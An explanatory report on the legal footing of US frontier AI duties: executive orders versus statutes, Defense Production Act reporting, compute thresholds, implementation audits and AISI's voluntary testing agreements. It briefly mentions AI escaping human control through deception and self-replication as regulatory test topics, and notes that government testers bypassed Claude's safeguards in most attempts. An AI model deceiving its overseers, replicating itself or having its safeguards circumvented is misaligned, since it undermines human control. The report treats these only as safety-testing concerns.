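# Executive Orders as the Basis for US Frontier AI Duties, and What a Statute Would Change

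## How orders, laws and budgets give federal agencies their duties

The United States government has so far dealt with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mainly through executive orders. An executive order is a signed directive from the president to federal agencies. President Joe Biden imposed the main federal duties on frontier developers through Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 ("the 2023 order"), which President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Under Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 ("the 2026 order"), developers may show their models to the government before release but do not have to. Members of Congress have introduced bills to codify, or write into law, parts of this executive policy. In December 2026 the federal approach still rested on orders and voluntary agreements.

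These measures address catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control of an AI system. How firmly an agency is bound to act depends on the source of its duty, because the source determines who can end it. An agency can also have a duty without the funds to carry it out.

### The agencies involved

A few bodies come up repeatedly, and Trump gave most of them tasks in the 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

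- The Commerce Department handles trade and industry, and houses the next two bodies.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical standards and is home to the government's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology.
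- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, decides under the 2026 order which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- The Treasury, the finance ministry, leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the same order.
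- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House budget office, and it also coordinates the drafting of executive orders.

### Four footings for a duty

A federal duty can come from a statute, an order that uses power delegated by a statute, an order that only manages the president's own staff, or a voluntary agreement.

A statute is a law passed by Congress. It can set up an office, give it tasks, and impose duties on companies. The president cannot cancel a statute, and the Constitution requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. A statutory duty ends when Congress repeals it, when a court strikes it down, or when it reaches a sunset date set by Congress and is not renewed.

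Congress can also give the president a power and let him decide when to use it. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, uses the example of the Defense Production Act, which Biden also relied on for the 2023 order's duties on developers. The act lets the president put defence-related contracts ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. Before he uses it to control the general civilian market for a material, he must find that the material is scarce and critical to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump made that finding for meat and poultry by executive order and delegated the power to the Secretary of Agriculture, with instructions to keep the processing plants running. The order could bind private meatpackers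 because an act of Congress had given the president the power he delegated to the secretary, and an order needs such a basis in statute to bind a private company.

A duty that rests on an executive order can end in more ways than a statutory one. The president or any successor can revoke the order, Congress can narrow or repeal the act that authorizes it, and a court can find that the order goes further than the act allows. The Supreme Court held a presidential order unconstitutional in 1952, after President Harry Truman had ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No statute authorized the order, and Congress had considered and rejected seizures of that kind five years earlier. Courts still usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.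 A president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

Two cases from 2018 show how much turns on the statute. The Supreme Court upheld Trump's limits on entry from certain countries because the immigration statute gave him very broad discretion. The Ninth Circuit appeals court struck down his order withholding federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, since the Constitution gives spending power to Congress and Congress had not delegated any of it for that purpose. (Richards adds that judges tend to give presidents more room on national security and foreign affairs than on domestic matters. It is not obvious which of those frontier AI would be.)

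Even without delegated power, a president can tell the officials under him how to use the powers and money they already have. Much of the 2026 order does this. For instance, Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives speeding up the defence of civilian government systems. Such instructions bind officials and affect companies only indirectly. The same president or a later one can withdraw them with a signature, and officials may neglect them if nobody in the White House follows up.

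A voluntary agreement has no legal compulsion behind it. NIST made agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements did not cover all frontier companies or provide for public transparency about the testing. The framework in the 2026 order is also voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Subject to any terms the two sides have signed, a company can leave such an arrangement without giving a reason, and a new administration can end it without revoking anything.

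### Undoing an order, undoing a law

The usual procedure for issuing an order comes from an executive order that President John F. Kennedy signed in 1962. An agency or the White House writes a draft, and OMB circulates it to interested agencies. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then reviews its legality, and the president signs. Richards reports that three drafts and three rounds of comments are common. But presidents face no consequences for skipping these steps, and they have issued some important orders without them.

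A valid executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office. A successor can revoke it without anyone's consent, but must issue another order to do so. In 2008 a counsellor to George W. Bush described an order on budget earmarks as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with". The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy through four presidents. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the younger Bush's order in January 2009. Each reversal came within about a month of the new president's inauguration.

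The 2023 order was also revoked. The Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) rescinded it and 77 other orders and actions with a single signature.

If a statute had imposed the same duties, Trump would have needed Congress to pass a repeal bill. The House of Representatives and the Senate must both pass such a bill, and the president must sign it. If he vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Most legislation also needs 60 of the 100 senators to advance because of the filibuster, the practice by which a minority can block a vote. Phillips (2026), in *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*, counted 53 Republican senators in July 2026, so even a president whose party held both chambers could not have had an ordinary statute repealed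 without votes from outside his party.

The same hurdles apply to passing a statute as to repealing one, which is a large part of why presidents use executive orders. Budget measures are an exception, because they can pass by a simple majority through a process called reconciliation. Republicans used it twice in Trump's second term to pass spending without Democratic votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Because reconciliation is for budget measures, it is a poor fit for rules on how companies test AI models.

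The 60-vote rule is a Senate practice, and a majority could drop it. Cole's *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* reported that it was still in place in November 2026, with Democrats due to take both chambers in January 2027. The incoming majority leader, Chuck Schumer, has since promised talks on its future, calling it "something we are going to discuss at great length in our caucus", as quoted in the conservative outlet RedState's *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026). Even if his party drops the rule, a bill that Trump opposes would need two-thirds of both chambers to survive a veto. So any frontier AI statute before January 2029 needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

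The veto also explains why Congress seldom uses its power to overturn executive orders. Presidents can revoke orders they oppose without Congress, and they will veto bills to overturn orders they support. Richards cites a 1999 study that counted 239 orders Congress had modified or repealed up to then, and another study that puts the share below 4 percent. In 1993, for example, Congress removed the legal effect of an order setting up a fetal tissue bank, and in 2005 it revoked a 1912 order on a naval oil reserve. Congress cannot overturn orders that rest on authority the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as the power to recognize foreign governments.

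Congress can also make an order harder to undo. It codified several orders imposing sanctions on Russia, and a president who wants to lift those sanctions must now follow the procedure in the statute. Courts have also treated spending laws as approval of executive action after the fact. In 1937 the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified a transfer of shipping functions to the Commerce Department by funding the department to carry them out.

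### Why money and legal authority come separately

Federal agencies need permission and money to act, and Congress normally provides these in separate laws. An authorization creates or continues an office or programme, and often sets how much Congress may spend on it. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. The separation dates from the 1830s, when members of the House complained that policy disputes were delaying spending bills. The House adopted a rule in 1837 against appropriations for purposes not already authorized by law, and the Senate followed in 1850, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2020) recounts.

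This order of events comes from Congress's own rules, not the Constitution, and Congress often sets it aside. An appropriation passed without a current authorization is still valid, and the agency can spend it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) identified 1,447 funding authorizations that had expired before 2026, 512 of which were associated with $494 billion in 2026 appropriations. In these cases the guidance on how much to spend has expired, but many of the programmes may still be based on a permanent law.

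An office that exists only by executive decision is more vulnerable to losing its funding or being closed. Under House precedents, an executive order does not count as an authorization unless it derives from a statute, so the office must rely on its parent department's general powers. House members can challenge any line of a spending bill that lacks authority, and a successful challenge removes the line, although the House frequently waives the rule in advance. The Senate applies its version more loosely, mostly to amendments from individual senators. Even if the office is funded, it must seek money again the next year, and no statute requires the department to keep it open. AISI began as this kind of office.

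Congress can also create a duty and then provide less money than it authorized, or none, even when the authorizing law calls for "not less than" a certain sum. The duty remains, because the Supreme Court has taken the view since 1886 that a shortfall alone does not repeal a law. But the agency generally cannot move money from another account to fill the gap. Congress can go further and forbid spending on a task, which stops the work but leaves the duty in the statute. Supporters of a law on AI testing therefore have to get it passed and then secure funding for it every year.

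### The clauses at the end of an order

Presidents usually end an order with a few stock provisions, which are word for word the same in Trump's revocation order of January 2025 and his 2026 order. A reader who skips them can easily overestimate what the rest of the order guarantees.

One provision preserves the authority that the law gives a department or its head, along with OMB's role in budget and legislative proposals. If Congress has left a decision to the Secretary of Commerce, it remains the secretary's, whatever else is in the order.

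Officials must also carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", a phrase that gives them no added power. An agency cannot do what a statute forbids or demand what no law permits it to demand, and a company facing such a demand can object on that ground. Trump went further in the 2026 order, ruling out any reading of its section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence or permit.

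The words "subject to the availability of appropriations" follow in the same sentence. An order cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so every task depends on existing funds. For example, Trump wanted the vulnerability clearinghouse formed within 30 days, but the Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for the 2027 fiscal year. A software company that plans around the clearinghouse is therefore relying on funding that may not be available.

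Under its last provision, the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Trump directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, access to covered frontier models, but a hospital that receives nothing cannot sue under the order. Likewise, the order provides for confidentiality and intellectual-property protection for models that developers share, but a developer whose model leaked would have to rely on a contract or a statute.

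The clause does not protect agencies from every lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, does not allow direct review of the president's own actions. The Act does allow courts to review what agencies do to carry out his orders, and to set aside agency actions that conflict with a statute.

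## 2019–2022: the first AI orders survive a change of president

Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term, in February 2019 and December 2020, and both were still in force when Biden signed his own in 2023. Congress also passed several AI statutes between December 2020 and December 2022. The three main statutes gave agencies tasks similar to those in the orders, and auditors later checked how many of these tasks the agencies had done.

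### Two orders on the government's own AI

*Executive Order 13859* (2019), Trump's first AI order, was mainly about research and competition with other countries. It launched the "American AI Initiative", coordinated by the Select Committee on AI, a group of senior officials under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets and report each year what they planned to spend on it. The order set no minimum, and the money still had to come from Congress.

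Several tasks had deadlines, counted from 11 February 2019:

- Within 90 days, OMB had to invite the public to ask for better access to federal data for AI research.
- Within 120 days, the national security adviser had to deliver a plan for protecting American AI technology from rival countries.
- Within 180 days, NIST had to publish a plan for federal work on AI technical standards.
- Also within 180 days, OMB had to send agencies a memorandum on regulating AI, including ways to lower barriers to its use. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to send back their own plans.

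NIST published its plan on 9 August 2019, a day before the deadline. OMB issued its memorandum in November 2020, 15 months late.

The second order, *Executive Order 13960*, covered civilian agencies' own use of AI. Trump signed it on 3 December 2020, seven weeks before he left office, and it set out nine principles. For instance, the benefits of a use should significantly outweigh its risks, experts should be able to understand the results, and agencies should be able to switch off systems that don't work as intended.

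The order also required agencies to list their AI uses. The Chief Information Officers Council, made up of the agencies' technology chiefs, had 60 days to set a format. Each agency then had 180 days to compile its first inventory, which it had to update every year. Within 120 days of finishing, it had to publish the inventory as far as the law and secrecy allowed, and decide how to fix or retire any system that did not meet the principles. Trump exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, research projects, and AI built into ordinary commercial products such as word processors.

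### Biden keeps both orders

On 20 January 2021, Biden revoked several of Trump's orders, including one that made agencies find two regulations to repeal for every new one and another that restricted diversity training. He left the two AI orders in place, most likely because Democrats had little to object to in them. Trump had used both to ask agencies to protect privacy and civil liberties, and similar ideas already had support from both parties in Congress. Kamala Harris, the new vice president, had co-sponsored the AI in Government Act with Republicans as a senator. The duties also fell on agencies, so companies and interest groups had less reason to press for repeal than unions and employers had with the contractor notices that four successive presidents fought over.

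Most of the deadlines in the second order came after the inauguration, so the inventories depended on Biden's officials. The Chief Information Officers Council published the format in October 2021, eight months late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, then reviewed 23 large civilian agencies. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that 20 of them had sent OMB inventories for fiscal year 2022, listing 1,241 current and planned uses in total. The other three reported no uses. When the council revised the format for 2023, it asked agencies to state whether each use was consistent with Trump's order.

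Biden's 2023 order amended one part of it. Trump had required each agency to name a "responsible official" for AI, and all 23 had done so. The 2023 order replaced these officials with chief AI officers.

Officials neglected other parts. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had until 17 January 2021, three days before Trump left office, to list staff rotation programmes that could bring AI experts into agencies. It still had not done so in September 2023. More than a year after the August 2022 deadline, eight of the 20 agencies with inventories had no plan for fixing or retiring systems that did not meet the principles.

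Only five of the 20 inventories were complete. Nine agencies included research projects that the order had exempted, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed the development stage of one use as "FDA approved", which was not one of the options.

An order can therefore remain in force under a new president who does not object to it. But both parties accepted the aims of these first orders, and the orders required nothing of companies, so their survival is weak evidence that an order imposing duties on AI developers would also survive.

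### Three statutes inside larger bills

Congress attached the three main AI statutes of these years to much larger bills that it was going to pass anyway. A GAO timeline also lists two narrower laws: the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act of December 2020, on research into detecting AI-generated fakes, and the AI Training Act of October 2022, on training for federal purchasing staff.

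The AI in Government Act of 2020 became law on 27 December 2020 as part of the year-end spending package. Congress gave OMB until 23 September 2021 to send agencies a memorandum on buying and using AI, including how to spot and reduce discrimination, and told it to update the guidance every two years for ten years. Agencies had 180 days after the memorandum was issued to publish a plan for following it or a statement that they did not use AI. OPM had to identify the skills that AI jobs need, create or update a job category for them, and forecast how many such staff each agency would need in two and five years. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had to set up an AI Center of Excellence to help agencies adopt AI.

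The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 was part of the annual defence bill, which Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto, and the Act became law on 1 January 2021, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. It created a National AI Initiative Office in the White House to coordinate federal AI research, and an advisory committee that first met in 2022. It also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST released in January 2023.

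Biden signed the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022, again as part of the defence bill. The act wrote the inventories into law, requiring agencies to maintain lists of their AI uses for five years, share them with each other and publish them where possible. A president could no longer end the inventories just by revoking Trump's order. The act also told OMB to consider the principles in Trump's order when it wrote the guidance due under the 2020 act, in a passage that the customs-law site CustomsMobile reproduces. By then OMB was more than a year late with the guidance.

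### The Stanford audit of December 2022

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, written by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho for Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), was the first detailed check of this work. It came out on 20 December 2022, three days before Biden signed the Advancing American AI Act. The paper's three pillars were the two Trump orders and the AI in Government Act.

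They broke these documents down into 45 requirements and looked for public evidence that each had been carried out. They also searched up to 220 federal agencies for inventories of AI uses and for the plans in which agencies were meant to identify their powers to regulate AI.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements. They found no regulatory plan for 88 percent of the agencies they examined. Roughly half the agencies, including some that were clearly using machine learning, had not published an inventory.

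The researchers relied on public evidence, so their figure is a minimum. For example, they counted OPM's plan for updating AI job categories as undone, but GAO later found that OPM had sent it to Congress in December 2021. The results for the inventories are also better in GAO's audit, partly because GAO studied only the largest civilian agencies and could see their unpublished documents. But agencies were required to publish their inventories, so an unpublished one was still a failure unless the agency had grounds for secrecy.

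### What GAO found a year later

GAO tracked 18 requirements from the same two orders, the 2020 act, and OMB's memorandum on regulation. It individually assessed some offices with government-wide tasks. The table sorts those results, which date from September to November 2023, by the source of the duty.

| Source of the duty | Carried out | Partly carried out | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
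| Order 13859 (2019) | OMB memorandum on regulation; NIST standards plan; consultation on that plan | OSTP's choice of agencies to carry out the order | None |
| Order 13960 (2020) | OMB policy roadmap; AI track in a federal fellowship | None | OPM list of staff rotation programmes; OPM report on using them |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | OPM plan sent to Congress; AI Center of Excellence | OPM work on AI skills, jobs and forecasts | OMB memorandum on buying and using AI |

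By this count, officials had fully carried out five of eight tasks under the orders and two of four under the statute. These numbers are too small to show that either the orders or the statute worked better, and some of the completed tasks owed little to the instruction to do them. GSA had set up the Center of Excellence in 2019, before Congress required it, and officials said the fellowship track dated from March 2020, nine months before Trump ordered it. GAO counted OMB's roadmap, due in June 2021, as done only because Biden's 2023 order laid out future guidance.

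The missing OMB memorandum did the most damage because the agencies' plans under the act depended on it. This is why the Agriculture Department's plan was still pending in 2023. NASA published its own framework for ethical AI in 2021 without waiting for OMB. OMB officials told GAO that they were working on the act's requirements but gave no completion date.

OMB published a draft in November 2023 in response to Biden's new order, more than two years after the statutory deadline for the final version. Officials also moved faster on the rest of that order. GAO's follow-up audit of September 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*, found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and staffing requirements selected for review, though this does not show that they carried out the whole order. A plausible explanation for the faster pace is that the 2023 order came from the president these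 officials worked for, while the 2020 act was a small part of a huge spending law that few people in the White House had reason to follow up.

Congress could do little to make OMB act beyond calling its officials to hearings or attaching conditions to its budget. A court can order an agency to do something specific that a statute requires, but only if the delay has harmed the person who sues, and probably no one could have shown harm from a late internal memorandum. Because the duty came from a statute, OMB still owed agencies guidance under the 2020 act after Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025.

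Some tasks were not done because it was unclear which agencies were responsible for them. Trump had let the heads of the Select Committee decide which agencies had to carry out the 2019 order. OSTP told GAO that they had picked 14 of the 23 agencies, but it had not announced the list. OSTP officials assumed that any agency with a member on the committee would know whether it was on the list, but two agencies told GAO they did not know. Of the six agencies that reported having powers to regulate AI, only the Health and Justice departments had written the plans that OMB asked for. The Interior Department blamed a lack of resources, and the Agriculture Department said its AI work was mostly internal research.

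Responsibility was spread across many offices, and none was answerable for the whole task. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, mostly to finish work that an order or a law had already required.

### No duties on developers

None of these orders or statutes required a company to test an AI model, report on it or secure it. In the 2019 order, Trump defined artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which left out private models. The 2020 order did apply to AI that contractors built or sold for an agency's use, so its principles might have appeared in a supplier's contract. But only the agency was responsible for following them.

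*AI Policy Challenges*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes the few federal laws on AI as covering "basic study and coordination rather than explicit regulation". NIST's risk framework was voluntary, and OMB's 2020 memorandum covered how agencies should use their existing regulatory powers, so neither gave the government a new power over AI companies.

OpenAI released GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models, six months before Trump signed the second order. No federal AI rule required the company to tell the government about it or any successor. Biden first imposed such a duty in the 2023 order, using the Defense Production Act.

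## 2023–2024: frontier AI duties built on the Defense Production Act

Biden signed the 2023 order on 30 October. Like Trump's earlier orders, it consisted mostly of instructions to agencies, but section 4.2 also covered private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require AI developers and the owners of very large computing clusters to report to the government. Biden used the Defense Production Act as the legal authority for this requirement.

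### Who had to report, and what

The duty fell on companies that were developing, or had shown that they intended to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". AGORA's archived copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), defines this as a model that learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

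Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. Developers could not avoid the duty by adding safeguards that kept users from a model's dangerous abilities.

The text in the Federal Register (2023) lists what these companies had to report "on an ongoing basis":

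- any training under way or planned, and the physical and cyber protections around it
- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected them, since a thief who copies the weights has the whole model
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Biden asked NIST to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, could be used to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself. Biden did not require developers to test their models, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. He also gave Commerce no power to block a model that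 did badly.

Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

### What the thresholds meant in chips and days

Biden left the permanent thresholds to Commerce but set interim ones in the order. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A computing cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

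Most leading American developers were buying Nvidia's H100 chip at the time. Nvidia rates it at about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, then the usual format for training. Chips lose time waiting for data, so a real training run might reach 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take one chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

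A developer would therefore have needed about 290 days to cross the threshold with 10,000 H100s, 116 days with 25,000, or 29 days with 100,000. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips would have cost about $140 million in each case.

A university laboratory could train a model that reaches the compute threshold for biological models. That takes 2,900 H100-days, or 100 H100s running for a month, and costs about $140,000.

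The cluster threshold is based on theoretical speed, so the 40 percent discount does not apply, and 10^20 operations per second is about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. But Biden did not specify the number format. An H100 performs twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold. The difference mattered by September 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI said it had switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis. The cluster's theoretical capacity was about 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 1 percent below the threshold, but almost double the threshold in 8-bit.

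### Which models crossed the line

Few developers publish their training compute, though Meta did for Llama 3.1. The other figures in this table are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train models.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training operations | Share of the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
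| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | roughly 4 × 10^26 | roughly 400% |

An outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so Gemini 1.0 Ultra might have crossed the reporting threshold, but GPT-4 almost certainly did not. BIS, the Commerce bureau that ran the reporting program, wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

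Grok 3 was the first widely known model clearly above the reporting threshold, and xAI released it four weeks after Trump revoked the order. But the duty to report began when a company planned a training run, and xAI did most of Grok 3's training while the order was in force. It would therefore have owed the government a report before releasing the model.

The lower threshold, for biological models, had an effect sooner. In June 2024 the American start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model that it said was trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times that threshold. The best-known chatbots were all still below the higher threshold that applied to them.

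This kind of threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows how many chips it will use before it knows what the model can do. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a developer whose model fell below the threshold but proved dangerous had no clear duty to report it.

### One survey and a proposed rule

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the executive order's deadline, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. It did not publish their answers, which the Defense Production Act makes confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

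The survey was a single exercise, whereas Biden had asked for continuing reports. BIS proposed a rule to make them routine, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it had started a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the line, or planned to do so within six months.
2. BIS would send the company questions on its training, weights, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
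3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter, until it had done so seven times in a row.

The rule BIS proposed would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It would have counted universities and other non-profit bodies as companies. It would not have applied to a Chinese developer training a model in China.

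BIS also closed two ways of getting under the threshold. It counted a multiply-and-add step, the basic calculation in a neural network, as two operations, so that a developer could not halve its total by counting it as one. And it defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training done after the main run.

For clusters, BIS proposed to raise the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and drop the requirement that the machines sit in one data centre. The second change would have prevented a company from avoiding reporting by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

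The burden on companies would have been light. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, that would be about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only round of reporting that BIS has publicly described.

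### Whether the Act covers AI reporting

Biden used the Act's power to collect information from businesses, which does not require a finding of scarcity. He did not use its powers over defence contracts or its power to pay companies to expand production.

The Act lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from anyone, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. This explicitly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defence. President Obama delegated the power to Commerce in 2012, which passed it on to BIS. Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

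In its proposed rule, BIS said this power reached AI developers because American defence companies would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. It said makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and security software were already using AI, and that these models could improve their products further. The government therefore had to know who was building the models and with what hardware.

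BIS also had to know how developers tested their models, since an unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, and how they protected the models from sabotage. It wanted the results of tests on weapons and hacking to prepare the defence industry for enemies who used the same technology. On this reasoning, even the results of testing a chatbot on pathogens count as information about the country's industrial base.

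The Act's definition of national defence helped BIS because it includes homeland security. Congress has broadened that definition over the years, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* notes.

The opposing argument is that Biden used a law about industrial production to regulate AI safety. Information collected under the Act has to help administer it, and Biden had announced no plan to allocate frontier models or subsidize their developers. The order's four testing topics concern harm to the public more than military supply.

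A permanent duty to disclose plans and safety tests every quarter also goes well beyond BIS's usual practice. The agency mostly surveys one industry at a time, at another agency's request, and asks about jobs, finances, supply chains and production.

Critics have made a similar complaint about other uses of the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defence and so turned the Act into a general tool of economic intervention. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a memo for the conservative Hudson Institute, Schadlow (2025) observes that some of the Act's hundreds of uses had little direct connection with defence. Some members of Congress objected when Biden used the Act to expand production of clean energy technology.

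BIS has the better argument that the Act's wording allows a survey, because a president has wide discretion to ask questions and frontier models have military uses. Its argument for standing quarterly reports is weaker. BIS would also have had less help from the courts after June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. No developer sued before Trump revoked the order, so no court settled the question.

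Even on the broadest reading, the Defense Production Act's information power only lets the government require companies to provide information. A duty to test models or delay a dangerous release would have needed a different law.

Biden used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for one related duty. He wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large AI models that could be useful in cyberattacks. He told Congress, in a message printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, that he was relying on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared under that act in 2015. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office.

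### The Act's own expiry date

The Defense Production Act is itself temporary. Congress gave it a sunset clause in 1950 and has renewed its provisions on at least 53 occasions since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A renewal passed in 2018 was due to run out on 30 September 2025, and Congress missed the date. It has since passed three short extensions:

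- In November 2025 it revived the Act until 30 January 2026.
- In December 2025 it used the annual defence bill to extend the Act to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records.
- In September 2026 it extended the Act to 11 December as part of a stopgap law that keeps federal agencies funded. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of that law, lists the extension among many others, from grain standards to flood insurance.

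A few provisions of the Act are permanent, but the power to collect information is not one of them. If Trump had kept the 2023 order, BIS would have lost its authority to demand reports for about six weeks in October and November 2025.

The Act was close to expiring again in early December 2026. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported on 3 December that Senate leaders wanted to combine another stopgap funding bill with the annual defence bill. Congress used bills of these two kinds for its last three extensions of the Act, so another short extension is likely. The Act's renewal then depends on unrelated disputes, and the main one in December was over money for military operations against Iran.

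### AISI and its first agreements

The 2023 order does not mention AISI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order, during the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. She placed it inside NIST, where it took on much of the testing work that Biden had assigned to NIST. Congress never passed the 2024 bills that would have put the institute into law.

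Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the institute's director in February 2024. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in that year's budget, less than a tenth of the cost of the 10^26-operation training run in the example above.

In July 2024 AISI published draft guidelines on how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. The guidelines were still a draft in January 2025.

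On 29 August 2024 AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to give AISI access to new models and to do research with it on how to measure and reduce risks. AISI planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

The two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They measured the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development. o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model they tested. The American testers got around Claude's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts.

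The agreements gave officials an early look at two leading models but left the release decisions to the companies. The public could not use the findings to judge those decisions in advance, because each report came out after the model did, four weeks later for Claude and about two weeks later for o1.

Commerce now dealt with the same developers through two bodies. BIS could compel them to send reports but had no mandate to test their models, and AISI could test the models only with the developer's consent.

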